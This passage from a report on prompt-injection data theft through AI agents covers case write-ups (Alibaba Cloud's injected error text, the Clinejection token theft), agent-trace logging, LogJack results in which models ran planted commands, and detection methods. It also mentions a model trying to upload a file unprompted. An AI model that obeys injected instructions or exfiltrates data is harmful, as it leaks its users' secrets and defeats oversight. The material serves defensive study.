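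None of this was needed to answer the queries. The list contains no passwords, but an agent's instructions can include confidential business rules, and a list of its tools would help an attacker plan a leak.

The developer checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. It had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and a different program received the same response when it used the official tool's exact identifier. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The company then confirmed that it had sent the text.

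Alibaba Cloud said on the social network Weibo on 2 December that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a control against automated abuse. The company said it wanted to separate suspicious traffic from normal use and would use the details only for security. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

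*AI Agents Linked to Tencent Cloud Probed Alibaba's Amap, Researchers Say* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents had recently made more than 2,600 attempts against another part of Alibaba, its map service. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't account for why the developer could trigger the response with a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged the account, though nobody has confirmed this.

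There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer sent none of the details and never contacted the address in the instructions, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received data from anyone else. The case therefore belongs with prompt-injection text found in the wild, although its author is known and has admitted writing it.

The Alibaba Cloud case also exposes a gap in the usual threat model. A company would probably list incoming email and web pages as untrusted, but might well leave out an error message from its own cloud provider. A valid certificate identifies the sender of a message but doesn't show that the instructions inside are safe to follow. Alibaba Cloud's stated motive doesn't reduce this risk, because an agent that would answer a supplier's security check would probably also answer a criminal who had broken into the supplier's systems and copied its wording.

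Google's kind of scan couldn't have found this text, because the service sent it only in reply to particular requests.

### The one well-documented theft

The strongest candidate for a confirmed theft involves Cline, a coding agent. In early 2026, its developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit on the project's GitHub page. The bot's software inserted each report's title into the model's prompt, so a stranger could give the model instructions by writing them in a title.

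Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains how the security researcher Adnan Khan combined this weakness with two older kinds. One was cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered files in storage that a later automated job will reuse, and the other was a flaw in how the project handled credentials. Together, the three weaknesses could let an outsider use the title of a bug report to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

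Khan published the flaw on 9 February, after the developers did not answer his emails. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs the dates from public GitHub records. The developers merged a repair about 30 minutes after Khan's post. But on 31 January, an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation had already opened and closed a series of test reports.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The developers withdrew the release and revoked the token after about eight hours. Anyone who updated in that period got an agent they hadn't asked for. Cline says no malicious code reached users, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute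 some.

The token was certainly stolen and misused, but the role of prompt injection is inferred. Snyk says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says only that the flaw "may have enabled" the theft. The timing and the suspicious test reports make that route likely. A record of the bot reading an injected title and then running the attacker's commands would confirm it.

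The public record up to early December 2026 contains one well-documented theft that was probably caused by prompt injection, and no theft in which every step is proven. The stolen token gave access to a company's software releases. The token was not the kind of business data at risk in the email assistant example.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes AI tools installing code inside corporate networks. Researchers had found unclaimed references on 120 domains in llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI systems. An attacker could claim one of these references and supply code through it. The installations are evidence that agents in ordinary use act on outside text, which is one step of an attack, but they don't show that anyone took data.

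### When the agent is the intruder

Breaches in which the attacker uses their own AI agent belong in a separate category. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case before Spain's data protection agency in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and gained access to personal data. The agency is investigating, so the account could still change.

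Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes another case, in which the attackers' own agent seizes AI models that are open to outsiders and uses them to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. The attackers hijack these models to get computing power at the victim's expense, rather than tricking a company's assistant into using its own permissions.

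An intruding agent has to break in, so it may leave failed logins, scans for weaknesses or sign-ins from unfamiliar places, which existing tools can detect. A hijacked agent may leave none of these signs because it already has permission to be there. An intruding agent can attack a company that doesn't use AI, so removing a company's own agents would not prevent such an attack.

### Are thefts rare, or do victims miss them?

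There are several reasons to think that data theft through prompt injection is rare. Google found crude attempts at it, and Proofpoint found sellers still testing their products. Current models also resist most known attacks, so criminals may get better results by deceiving people than by deceiving agents. If large thefts were common, some of the data should have turned up in ransom demands or on criminal markets, even if the victims' logs didn't record the theft.

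That argument is weaker for espionage, because a competitor who obtains a price list will use it quietly, and the company may lose a contract without learning why. Survey incident rates don't show how often this happens, since none of them measures theft by prompt injection. Dragos's canary experiment is a reason to take undetected theft seriously, because three AI providers had intruders and didn't know until the researchers told them.

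The formula for repeated attacks also shows how much depends on detection. If each theft has a probability d of becoming public with enough evidence to confirm its cause, the probability that none of N independent thefts does is

(1 − d)ᴺ

The probability that none of N thefts becomes public falls to 5% when N is roughly 3/d, where d is the chance that any one theft becomes public. If one theft in ten became public, more than about 30 thefts would probably have produced at least one documented case. If only one in a thousand did, there would still be a 5% chance that none of 3,000 thefts became public. The absence of a proven case involving business data is therefore weak evidence about the number of thefts unless victims usually find out. In practice thefts aren't independent, since one attacker may use the same email against many companies and a single discovery could expose them all.

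The two explanations probably apply to different attacks. Rarity is the better explanation for mass attacks through public web pages, because researchers have searched for injected prompts there and found few that could steal data. Nobody has published a comparable search for targeted emails to a single company, so both explanations remain open for those attacks.

Email providers could supply better evidence by searching incoming messages for injected instructions and publishing the number per million and the share aimed at data theft. Researchers could run decoy agents with ordinary mailboxes and fake secrets to measure how many attacks arrive and how many work. Companies could also put canaries in the files their real agents can open. If almost none were used within a year, theft would look rare. Repeated use of canaries at companies with no alerts would support the view that victims are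 missing thefts. Canaries would not reveal a thief who only reads what was stolen, so a low count would be weaker evidence than a high one.

Even a canary that leaks through an agent wouldn't prove prompt injection. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that a model asked to write a security rule had instead tried to upload a test string to a storage site in Beijing. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) mentions no attacker and no injected instructions. The model did this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and Cohere's test environment blocked the upload. A company that saw the same attempt in its network log could easily mistake it for the work of a hijacked agent.

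## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

An investigator needs to know what an agent read before acting in order to tell whether an attacker hijacked it or it misbehaved on its own. If the agent read an email and then uploaded data, the mail log contains the email and the network log contains the upload, but nothing connects them. An agent trace connects them in a linked record of one agent run that includes the request, everything the agent read, each tool call and its result, and whatever the agent sent out.

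The best place to record a trace is the program around the model, often called the harness. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this code determines whether the evidence is preserved. For example, if it replaces an old email with a summary to save space, the email's exact wording is lost from later steps. The model's own account is a poor substitute for a trace because a hijacked model may describe a leak as a routine delivery check.

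### The fields of an agent trace

| Field | Question it answers for an investigator |
|---|---|
| Person asking, and the request | Whose task was it, and did the task call for these steps? |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| Version of the model, instructions and tools | Could a recent change explain the behaviour, and can we repeat the run? |
| Every item read, with its origin | Which text could have influenced the agent, and who wrote it? |
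| Each tool call, with its arguments | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Result of each call | Did it work, and what private data entered the context window? |
| Destination and volume of egress | Where did data go, and how much could have left? |
| Any approval | Did a person allow the step, and what did that person see first? |

The arguments are the inputs the model writes into a call, such as the address of a page. A record without them looks the same whether the agent loaded a carrier's tracking page or a competitor's site. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives a similar example from finance, where permission to reach a payments service doesn't determine which payments an agent may make.

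The recorded origin has to be more specific than "mailbox", because a mailbox contains messages from both colleagues and strangers. The recorded model version should be that of the model that answered, since a provider may pass some requests to a different one. The volume of outbound data limits how much could have been lost. Two kilobytes is too small for a whole customer database, but large enough for its most valuable prices.

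*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved material influenced it. That reasoning can suggest where to look, but it comes from the same model that an attacker may have hijacked.

Every record also needs a run number and a step number. The host has to add both because the Model Context Protocol no longer includes a session identifier.

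### A trace of the price-list leak

This invented trace covers the run in which the email assistant leaked the price list.

| Run 4471 | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 09:14:02 | Employee 212 asks the email assistant, version 14, to summarise the week's messages about deliveries |
| Step 2 | 09:14:04 | Mailbox search for "delivery" returns four messages, one of them (message 88) from a new outside sender |
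| Step 3 | 09:14:09 | Shared file search for "price list" returns one confidential file |
| Step 4 | 09:14:13 | Web tool loads an address on a site new to the company; 1.9 kilobytes sent in the address; blank page returned; no approval required |
| Step 5 | 09:14:17 | Assistant gives the employee a summary of four messages |

The records for steps 2, 3 and 4 each look unremarkable alone. An analyst who links them can see that the request about deliveries doesn't explain the search for prices. The four emails were the only new text the agent received between the request and that search. The saved copy of message 88 contains the name of the site from step 4, and the saved arguments for step 4 contain figures from the file in step 3. Together, these records connect an outsider's text to a private file and then to a destination. The company can also use them to check whether other employees received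 the same message.

The order of events doesn't prove that message 88 caused the leak. The analyst could test this by repeating the run in an isolated copy of the system, several times with the message and several times without it. If the assistant searches for prices only when the message is present, the evidence that the message caused the leak is much stronger. Each condition needs more than one run because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical. The analyst also needs the same versions of the model, instructions and tools, which a supplier may have withdrawn by then.

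Real traces can have hundreds of steps, and finding the important one is hard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on Who&When, a collection of logs from failed multi-agent runs, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Those were ordinary failures rather than thefts, and newer models may do better. Still, a company that saves complete traces can't assume that software will be able to work out what happened.

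### What Zhang and colleagues propose to record

Zhang and colleagues attach records to each of the eight stages of a run, and they mark retrieval from documents or memory as a side branch of stage 3. The table lists their proposals against prompt injection.

| Stage | What happens | What to record or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user enters a request | The full text, and any suspicious phrases or imitation separators |
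| 2 | The program asks which tools are available | Unexpected fields, data types or lengths in the reply, and any instructions in it |
| 3 | The program sends the combined text to the model | Suspicious text, and where outside material sits in the input |
| 3, retrieval | The model draws on documents or memory | Each document's identity, rank, source, author and age, its content, and a hash of the passage |
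| 4 | The model plans tool calls | Nothing specific |
| 5 | The program runs the tools | The same checks as in stage 2, on each result |
| 6 | The program assembles the final input | Where outside material sits in it |
| 7 | The model writes the answer | Nothing specific |
| 8 | The program delivers the answer | Nothing specific |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the hash. An analyst can use it to check whether a document has changed since the agent retrieved it. But nobody can recover the original wording from a hash, and an attacker can blank an outside page after the theft, so the company also has to save the text of outside pages. Zhang and colleagues consider the position of outside material important because they expect models to give more weight to instructions near the end of the input.

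The prompt injection part of the scheme focuses on incoming text. In the price-list leak, it would preserve message 88, but it doesn't specifically require recording the address from step 4, where the evidence of theft is. Zhang and colleagues propose checking tool arguments and scanning answers for private data, but under other threats, such as misuse and data leakage. A company investigating leaks would need to combine the lists.

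Zhang and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not field-test their proposal. They did not measure how many attacks the records would reveal, how many false alarms they would cause or what they would cost to keep. Some of the proposed signs are also common in honest text. Suppliers often write "please send the signed copy", and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can be indistinguishable from malicious ones. Their case for saving the origin of each item is stronger, because an investigator can use the origin even if no filter recognised the attack.

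### Borrowed credentials and shared accounts

If an employee asks an agent about deliveries and the agent opens a price list, but the file server's log records only the employee, an investigator might accuse the employee of opening it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes such records as common when agents act on a user's behalf.

A shared service account protects the employee from that suspicion, but if twelve agents use the same account, the log doesn't show which one acted or who asked it to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised.

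The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. That is enough for an agent that works alone on a schedule, but when an assistant serves many employees, the record must also name the employee it was serving. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore recommends credentials that identify both. In a JSON Web Token, a widely used format for signed credentials, an "act" field can name the agent alongside the employee who delegated the task. A file server could then record that the email assistant opened a file for employee 212.

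Names can still get lost when a call passes through several systems. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that a service further along may not be able to identify the original caller, because an encrypted connection authenticates only its two ends. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party component to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, nobody can tell who started the task.

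The same paper measures this with attribution completeness, the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. Small losses add up. A chain from user to agent to component to tool to service has four links. If each link survives in 95% of actions, and the losses are independent, the whole chain survives in

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of them. *SARC* (2026) tries to prevent such losses by requiring every entry in a trace to identify who the agent acted for, which components planned and carried out the action, the tool, the authority behind it and the rules the system checked.

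Even a complete chain leads only to the employee who made an innocent request. To trace it further to the competitor, an investigator needs to know where message 88 came from.

### What current standards and products supply

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside software, has conventions for AI agents. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot is an example of the records a supplier provides to customers. The table compares the fields each defines.

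| Field | OpenTelemetry conventions | Microsoft Copilot audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Person asking | No dedicated field | Yes |
| Agent and version | Yes, when available | Yes |
| Model | Model requested and model that answered | Name, version and provider |
| Items read | Data source; text of results is optional | File or message identifier, sensitivity label, type of access |
| Tool arguments and results | Optional | Not among the common fields |
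| Destination and volume of egress | No dedicated field; a destination may appear in the arguments | Not among the common fields |
| Approval | No dedicated field | Not among the common fields |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool an agent uses, but the tool's arguments and result are recorded only if a developer turns them on. The conventions also advise against capturing prompts and answers by default, because this data is large and sensitive. A company that accepts the defaults would know that an agent loaded a web page, but not which page.

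OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a conversation identifier that can help link the steps. The project has since moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. According to TrueFoundry, an AI software vendor, they are still in development there, so field names may change. Developers can add missing fields, but another company's tools may not recognise them.

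Microsoft's log is strongest in recording what Copilot read. Each entry can list the files and messages Copilot accessed and flag any in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection. Another field shows whether Copilot used web search. Prompts and answers appear only as identifiers, but staff with the right permissions and policies can see the text in a separate Microsoft tool. The log is less useful when entries are incomplete, and Copilot has omitted file access before.

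Microsoft also logs changes to the agents themselves. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that administrators can now see when someone publishes, deploys, updates or removes an agent. Microsoft keeps the records for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence. For AI applications from other companies, it charges by the number of audit records, and the customer must enable this billing first.

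A company that builds its own agent can collect every field in the trace, but one that buys an agent depends on the supplier for them. Zhang and colleagues consider rigorous logging infeasible for outsiders who can see only a closed system's inputs and outputs, and they want cloud providers to give customers more of this information. A buyer can ask for it before signing a contract, when the supplier has most reason to agree.

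### Storage and privacy

Traces can become very large because the program sends the accumulated text to the model again at every step. Suppose a run has n steps and each adds s kilobytes. Saving each new item once takes ns kilobytes, but saving the model's full input every time takes

s(1 + 2 + … + n) = sn(n + 1)/2

If each of an agent's 20 steps adds 20 kilobytes of text, saving all the accumulated text at every step takes 4.2 megabytes, compared with 0.4 if the company saves each item once and has later steps refer to it. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 7.6 terabytes over 180 days, compared with 0.7. The company can use the smaller record provided it also records any shortening or reordering of the text.

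Deciding how long to keep traces is harder, because a company may not learn of a leak until it loses a contract months later. It could keep the names, times and destinations longer than the text, which takes up most of the space. But if it deletes the text of message 88 after a month, an investigator in the third month could still see that the assistant leaked the price list but might never learn why.

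The text also exposes employees. Someone might ask the assistant about sick leave, a dispute with a manager or a job in another department, and a complete trace would preserve the question. A manager with access could use this security record to monitor staff. OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems store the text separately and put only a reference in the trace, so that different people can access each part. An analyst could then begin with steps, times and destinations, and read an employee's words only after a second person agrees that the case justifies it.

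### Secrets copied into the log

A trace can expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books a flight correctly, while its logging system saves the customer's full card number and security code in plain text, where anyone with access to the log can read them. They propose tracking what share of sensitive fields the system masks before saving them, and monitoring who opens the logs.

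Masking can also destroy evidence. If the system replaces a stolen password with asterisks in both the file and the web request, an analyst can't confirm that they contained the same password. The system can avoid this by substituting a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Equal passwords produce equal hashes, so the analyst can match them without seeing the password. An ordinary hash is less safe for card numbers, because a thief can compute the hash of every likely number until one matches. Neither kind of hash helps if the model rewords the data before sending it.

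### Protecting the trace from tampering

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that the system hold any request to delete audit records until a person approves it.

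The program around the model still has to add records, and an intruder who controls that program could try to alter old ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes hash chains to make this detectable. If rᵢ is record number i and H is the hash function, each record gets the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing the record for step 3 also changes the correct fingerprints for steps 4 and 5. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system that the agent and its administrators can't change.

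A hash chain protects only the records a program wrote. It can't reveal that a record was false from the start or that the program left one out. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* objects to using logs as evidence of a party's behaviour when that same party writes, stores and displays them. An independent record, such as the log from a company's proxy, helps with this. If the proxy logged a web request that isn't in the agent's trace, either the trace is incomplete or something other than the agent made the request.

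### Logs as a route for prompt injection

Companies increasingly use agents to read logs and diagnose faults, but logs often contain text written by outsiders. When a customer's input makes a website fail, the error message may include that input, so anyone who can use the site can get text to the agent that investigates the error.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with 42 sample texts in five categories of cloud log data, including error reports and software build output. Of these, 32 contained planted commands and ten were harmless. Eight models investigated the logs with tools for reading them and running commands. The test system intercepted every command, so none took effect. Each model received each text five times under each of three sets of instructions, which gives 160 attack runs per model for each set.

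In the "active" condition, the instructions let the model fix problems. In the "passive" condition, they told it to report its findings and not to run any fixes. In a third condition, they pressed it to apply fixes directly. The table gives the main results for the first two conditions. A command is "dangerous" here if Shah's software classified it as risky, whether or not an attacker had planted it.

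| Model | Attempted the planted command, active | Attempted the planted command, passive | Any dangerous command, active | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
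| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the model not to run fixes helped a great deal, but it didn't stop Llama. Recognising an attack wasn't enough to prevent dangerous commands either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 115 of 160 active runs and never copied a planted command, but it attempted other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160. It attempted none in the 50 runs with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on hostile ones, so a dangerous command alone is weak evidence of an attack.

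Filters did little to help. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's detected none, although Shah reports that both filters recognised the same texts when they weren't in a log. An open-source filter also detected one attack, and raised a false alarm on a harmless text. Amazon's filter didn't inspect tool results.

Shah wrote all the attacks by hand, classified commands with simple, unvalidated text patterns, and gave the agents tools that accept any command. A real agent may have less freedom. The tests date from April 2026, when several of the models were already old. The percentages don't predict how a current product would behave, but they are good evidence that text in a log should be treated as untrusted.

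The same applies to agent traces, which preserve injected instructions on purpose. An agent that investigates run 4471 will read the competitor's paragraph in message 88, along with the contents of the price list. Shah recommends limiting such agents to the tools they need. An agent that can only read logs can't change the systems it investigates, but it could still write a false report if it followed instructions in the trace, so a person should check its conclusions against the original records.

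## How reliably can a leak be detected?

A trace helps only after somebody suspects a leak. Several detection methods catch most attacks in published tests. But in daily use, attacks are probably so rare among an agent's actions that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Canaries are the main exception, but they reveal only leaks that involve them.

| Method | What it observes | When it can act | How it fails |
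|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Emails, web pages and other tool results | Before the text enters the context window | Misses unfamiliar attacks and flags harmless text |
| Check of tool calls | The user's request and each proposed call | Before the call runs | Misjudges what the user authorised |
| Departure from usual behaviour | The pattern and content of the agent's actions | During the run or after it | Flags unusual but legitimate work |
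| Egress alert | Destination, size and content of outgoing traffic | Before data leaves, if the check can hold the request | Misses trusted destinations and reworded data |
| Canary | Use or appearance of a planted secret | Usually after the leak | Misses leaks of anything else |
| Signal from inside the model | The model's internal state as it reads | Before the model writes anything | Responds to a coincidental pattern, and needs access to the model |

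### Classifiers on incoming text

In the price-list leak, a classifier that checks incoming text would have had one chance to raise an alarm, when the mailbox search returned message 88. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such classifiers on the kind of text agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, so any alarm on the text they returned was false.

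At their default settings, the classifiers flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless results. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its highest possible attack score to a message confirming a password change. It also flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results. Because one false alarm can stop a task, these flags would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu then adjusted each classifier to flag 1% of harmless texts and measured how many attacks it caught. The table also includes BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

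| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard's training data explains its odd results. The data includes 1,116 BIPIA texts, so PIGuard had been trained on material very similar to that test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught those 53 slightly less often (52.1%) than the nine that were not in its training data (55.8%). Detection seems to depend more on the form of the surrounding text than on the wording of the attack. Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on text resembling tool results, and Liu found none of the test attacks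 in that training data.

A general language model can also judge incoming text, but its accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that four versions of the instructions gave detection rates from 11% to 93%, with false alarms rising from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Checks of tool calls against the request

A check that compares each tool call with the user's request could have stopped the price-list leak without finding anything suspicious in message 88.

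Anthropic built a check of this kind, called auto mode, into its coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. An attacker's text in a tool result therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad decision. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those blocks.

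The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed attacks from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the complete check missed 17%, usually because it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. These 52 cases are more realistic than the artificial ones, but the sample is small, and an agent can exceed its instructions without any attacker.

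Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

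The same article reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

Other checks of this kind raised more false alarms. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) used a language model to judge tool calls. The model blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the one successful attack. One attack is too few to estimate a detection rate, but the false alarm rate is based on 367 decisions.

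*AgentTracer* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 3.52% for a similar check on 100 agent logs without attacks. That figure excludes 25 flagged steps where the agent had strayed from the task on its own. A security team would also receive those alerts, for a total of 38 in 394 steps, or 9.6%.

### Unusual behaviour and egress

A company can monitor its agents for unusual behavior, as banks do with card payments, but agents often do unexpected things without an attacker. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that records the operating system requests and network traffic of every program an agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task. To detect attacks, the system instead checks for actions an agent must never take, and it flagged four of five categories of attack with no false alerts.

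*Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls that don't fit records of legitimate runs. It also tracks whether each value in a call came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. The email assistant often loads addresses from suppliers' emails, so the competitor's address would fit that pattern, but an address containing figures from a private file would not.

Attacks are much easier to detect from the content of tool calls than from their pattern alone. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on whole agent sessions, some of which contained attacks. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a rough fingerprint of the inputs reached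 0.64. With the text of the inputs and results, the same type of detector reached 0.92, caught 77% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless ones. A company that logs only tool names would therefore have little information for detecting attacks.

An egress alert is triggered by the last step of a leak, so it can catch one even if the agent's answer looks harmless, as most answers did in the Silent Egress experiment. For the email assistant, the company could limit alerts to runs in which the assistant reads both outside text and a private file, then contacts a new site. That would exclude most of the assistant's traffic, though some harmless runs would still trigger alerts.

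### Canaries

*PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with defining the idea of planted fake secrets and lists four early kinds: user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The company could put a false supplier login in its shared files and raise an alert if anyone tries to sign in with it. Services such as Canarytokens provide documents and web links that notify their owner when somebody opens them.

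Agents make some canary alerts less reliable. An employee may never open a decoy file, but an assistant could open it during an ordinary search because it contains matching words. An alert when the canary leaves the company or somebody uses it is stronger evidence of theft than an alert when an agent reads it, but by then the theft may already be complete.

Canaries that contact their owner also fail if the thief is offline, uses an anonymous connection or passes the file through a service that removes active content. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures and proposes hiding a signed identifier in the text itself instead, for example with invisible characters, so that an AI provider can look for it before a model reads the document. In the paper's tests, identifiers survived all ordinary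 copying and clean-up, and the signature check produced no false positives. But the scheme needs the provider's cooperation, and it would probably miss an agent that sends out a summary in its own words.

### The credential-leak study

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of an attack in those numbers. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, June 2026) combined a probe with canaries and a running total of leaked information to try to detect when an agent was about to reveal passwords or keys from its context window.

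The probe reads activations from the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt, once the model has processed both the secret and the request. It compares them with activations from 500 harmless prompts and raises an alarm if the difference looks like an attempt to reach the secret. The probe runs before the model writes anything, so an attacker can't avoid it just by asking for the secret in encoded form.

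On a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The study's combined accuracy measure implies that the probe caught at least 98% of the attacks. In a broader test with attacks from four public collections, it caught 88%. The table shows this test's results, with false alarms measured on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Configuration | Attacks caught | False alarms | Access to the model's internal state |
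|---|---|---|---|
| Canary check on the output | 30% | 0% | Not needed |
| Canaries and running total, without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | Not needed |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | Needed |
| Everything | 94% | 1.8% | Needed |

A company that uses a closed model through its supplier's service can't read the model's internal state, so it can use only the first two configurations. To use a probe, it could run an open model on its own hardware or rely on a supplier that runs the probe.

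The canaries did much better in a separate small set of scenarios, where they caught every leak. One reason for caution is that an attacker may take the real key and leave the canaries. If there are m real keys and k canaries, and an attacker picks one at random, Chauhan and Revankar put the probability of detection at

k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked canary. With one real key, four canaries and a β of 1%, this is about 79%. It falls towards zero if the attacker can tell which key the agent's tools actually use.

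The running total is meant to catch attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. A trained model estimates how many bits of information about the secret each reply reveals, and the system acts when the sum approaches a limit. It caught 90% of the slow leaks with no false blocks, while a filter that checked each reply separately caught 12%. But Chauhan and Revankar tested it on only 50 artificial 20-turn conversations that they had made themselves. Even if real conversations were just like these, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The estimate for one reply can't exceed 4.09 bits and the limit in the test was 10, so a secret that leaks in a single reply won't trigger the system. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

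The study leaves out secrets sent in the inputs of tool calls, which is how the price list left the company. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend checking those inputs in the same way.

Very high scores for probes in general also give reason for doubt. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect injected text in tool results. In the usual test, a simple formula using only position in the conversation and text length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 with no access to the model, because attacks tended to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer.

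Kale and Vishwanath then gave six open models the same conversations without the injection. Ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of these conversations, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data cut those rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the retrained probes still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and 82% in applications absent from their training data. Chauhan and Revankar's probe may not use the same shortcut, since it looks for access to credentials, but their results need a similar check.

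### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, 10 of which are malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the false alarm rate is lower than most of those above.

The detector catches 9 of the 10 malicious actions and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The security team therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 (0.9%) are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes 84 hours.

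In general, if a share p of actions is malicious, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

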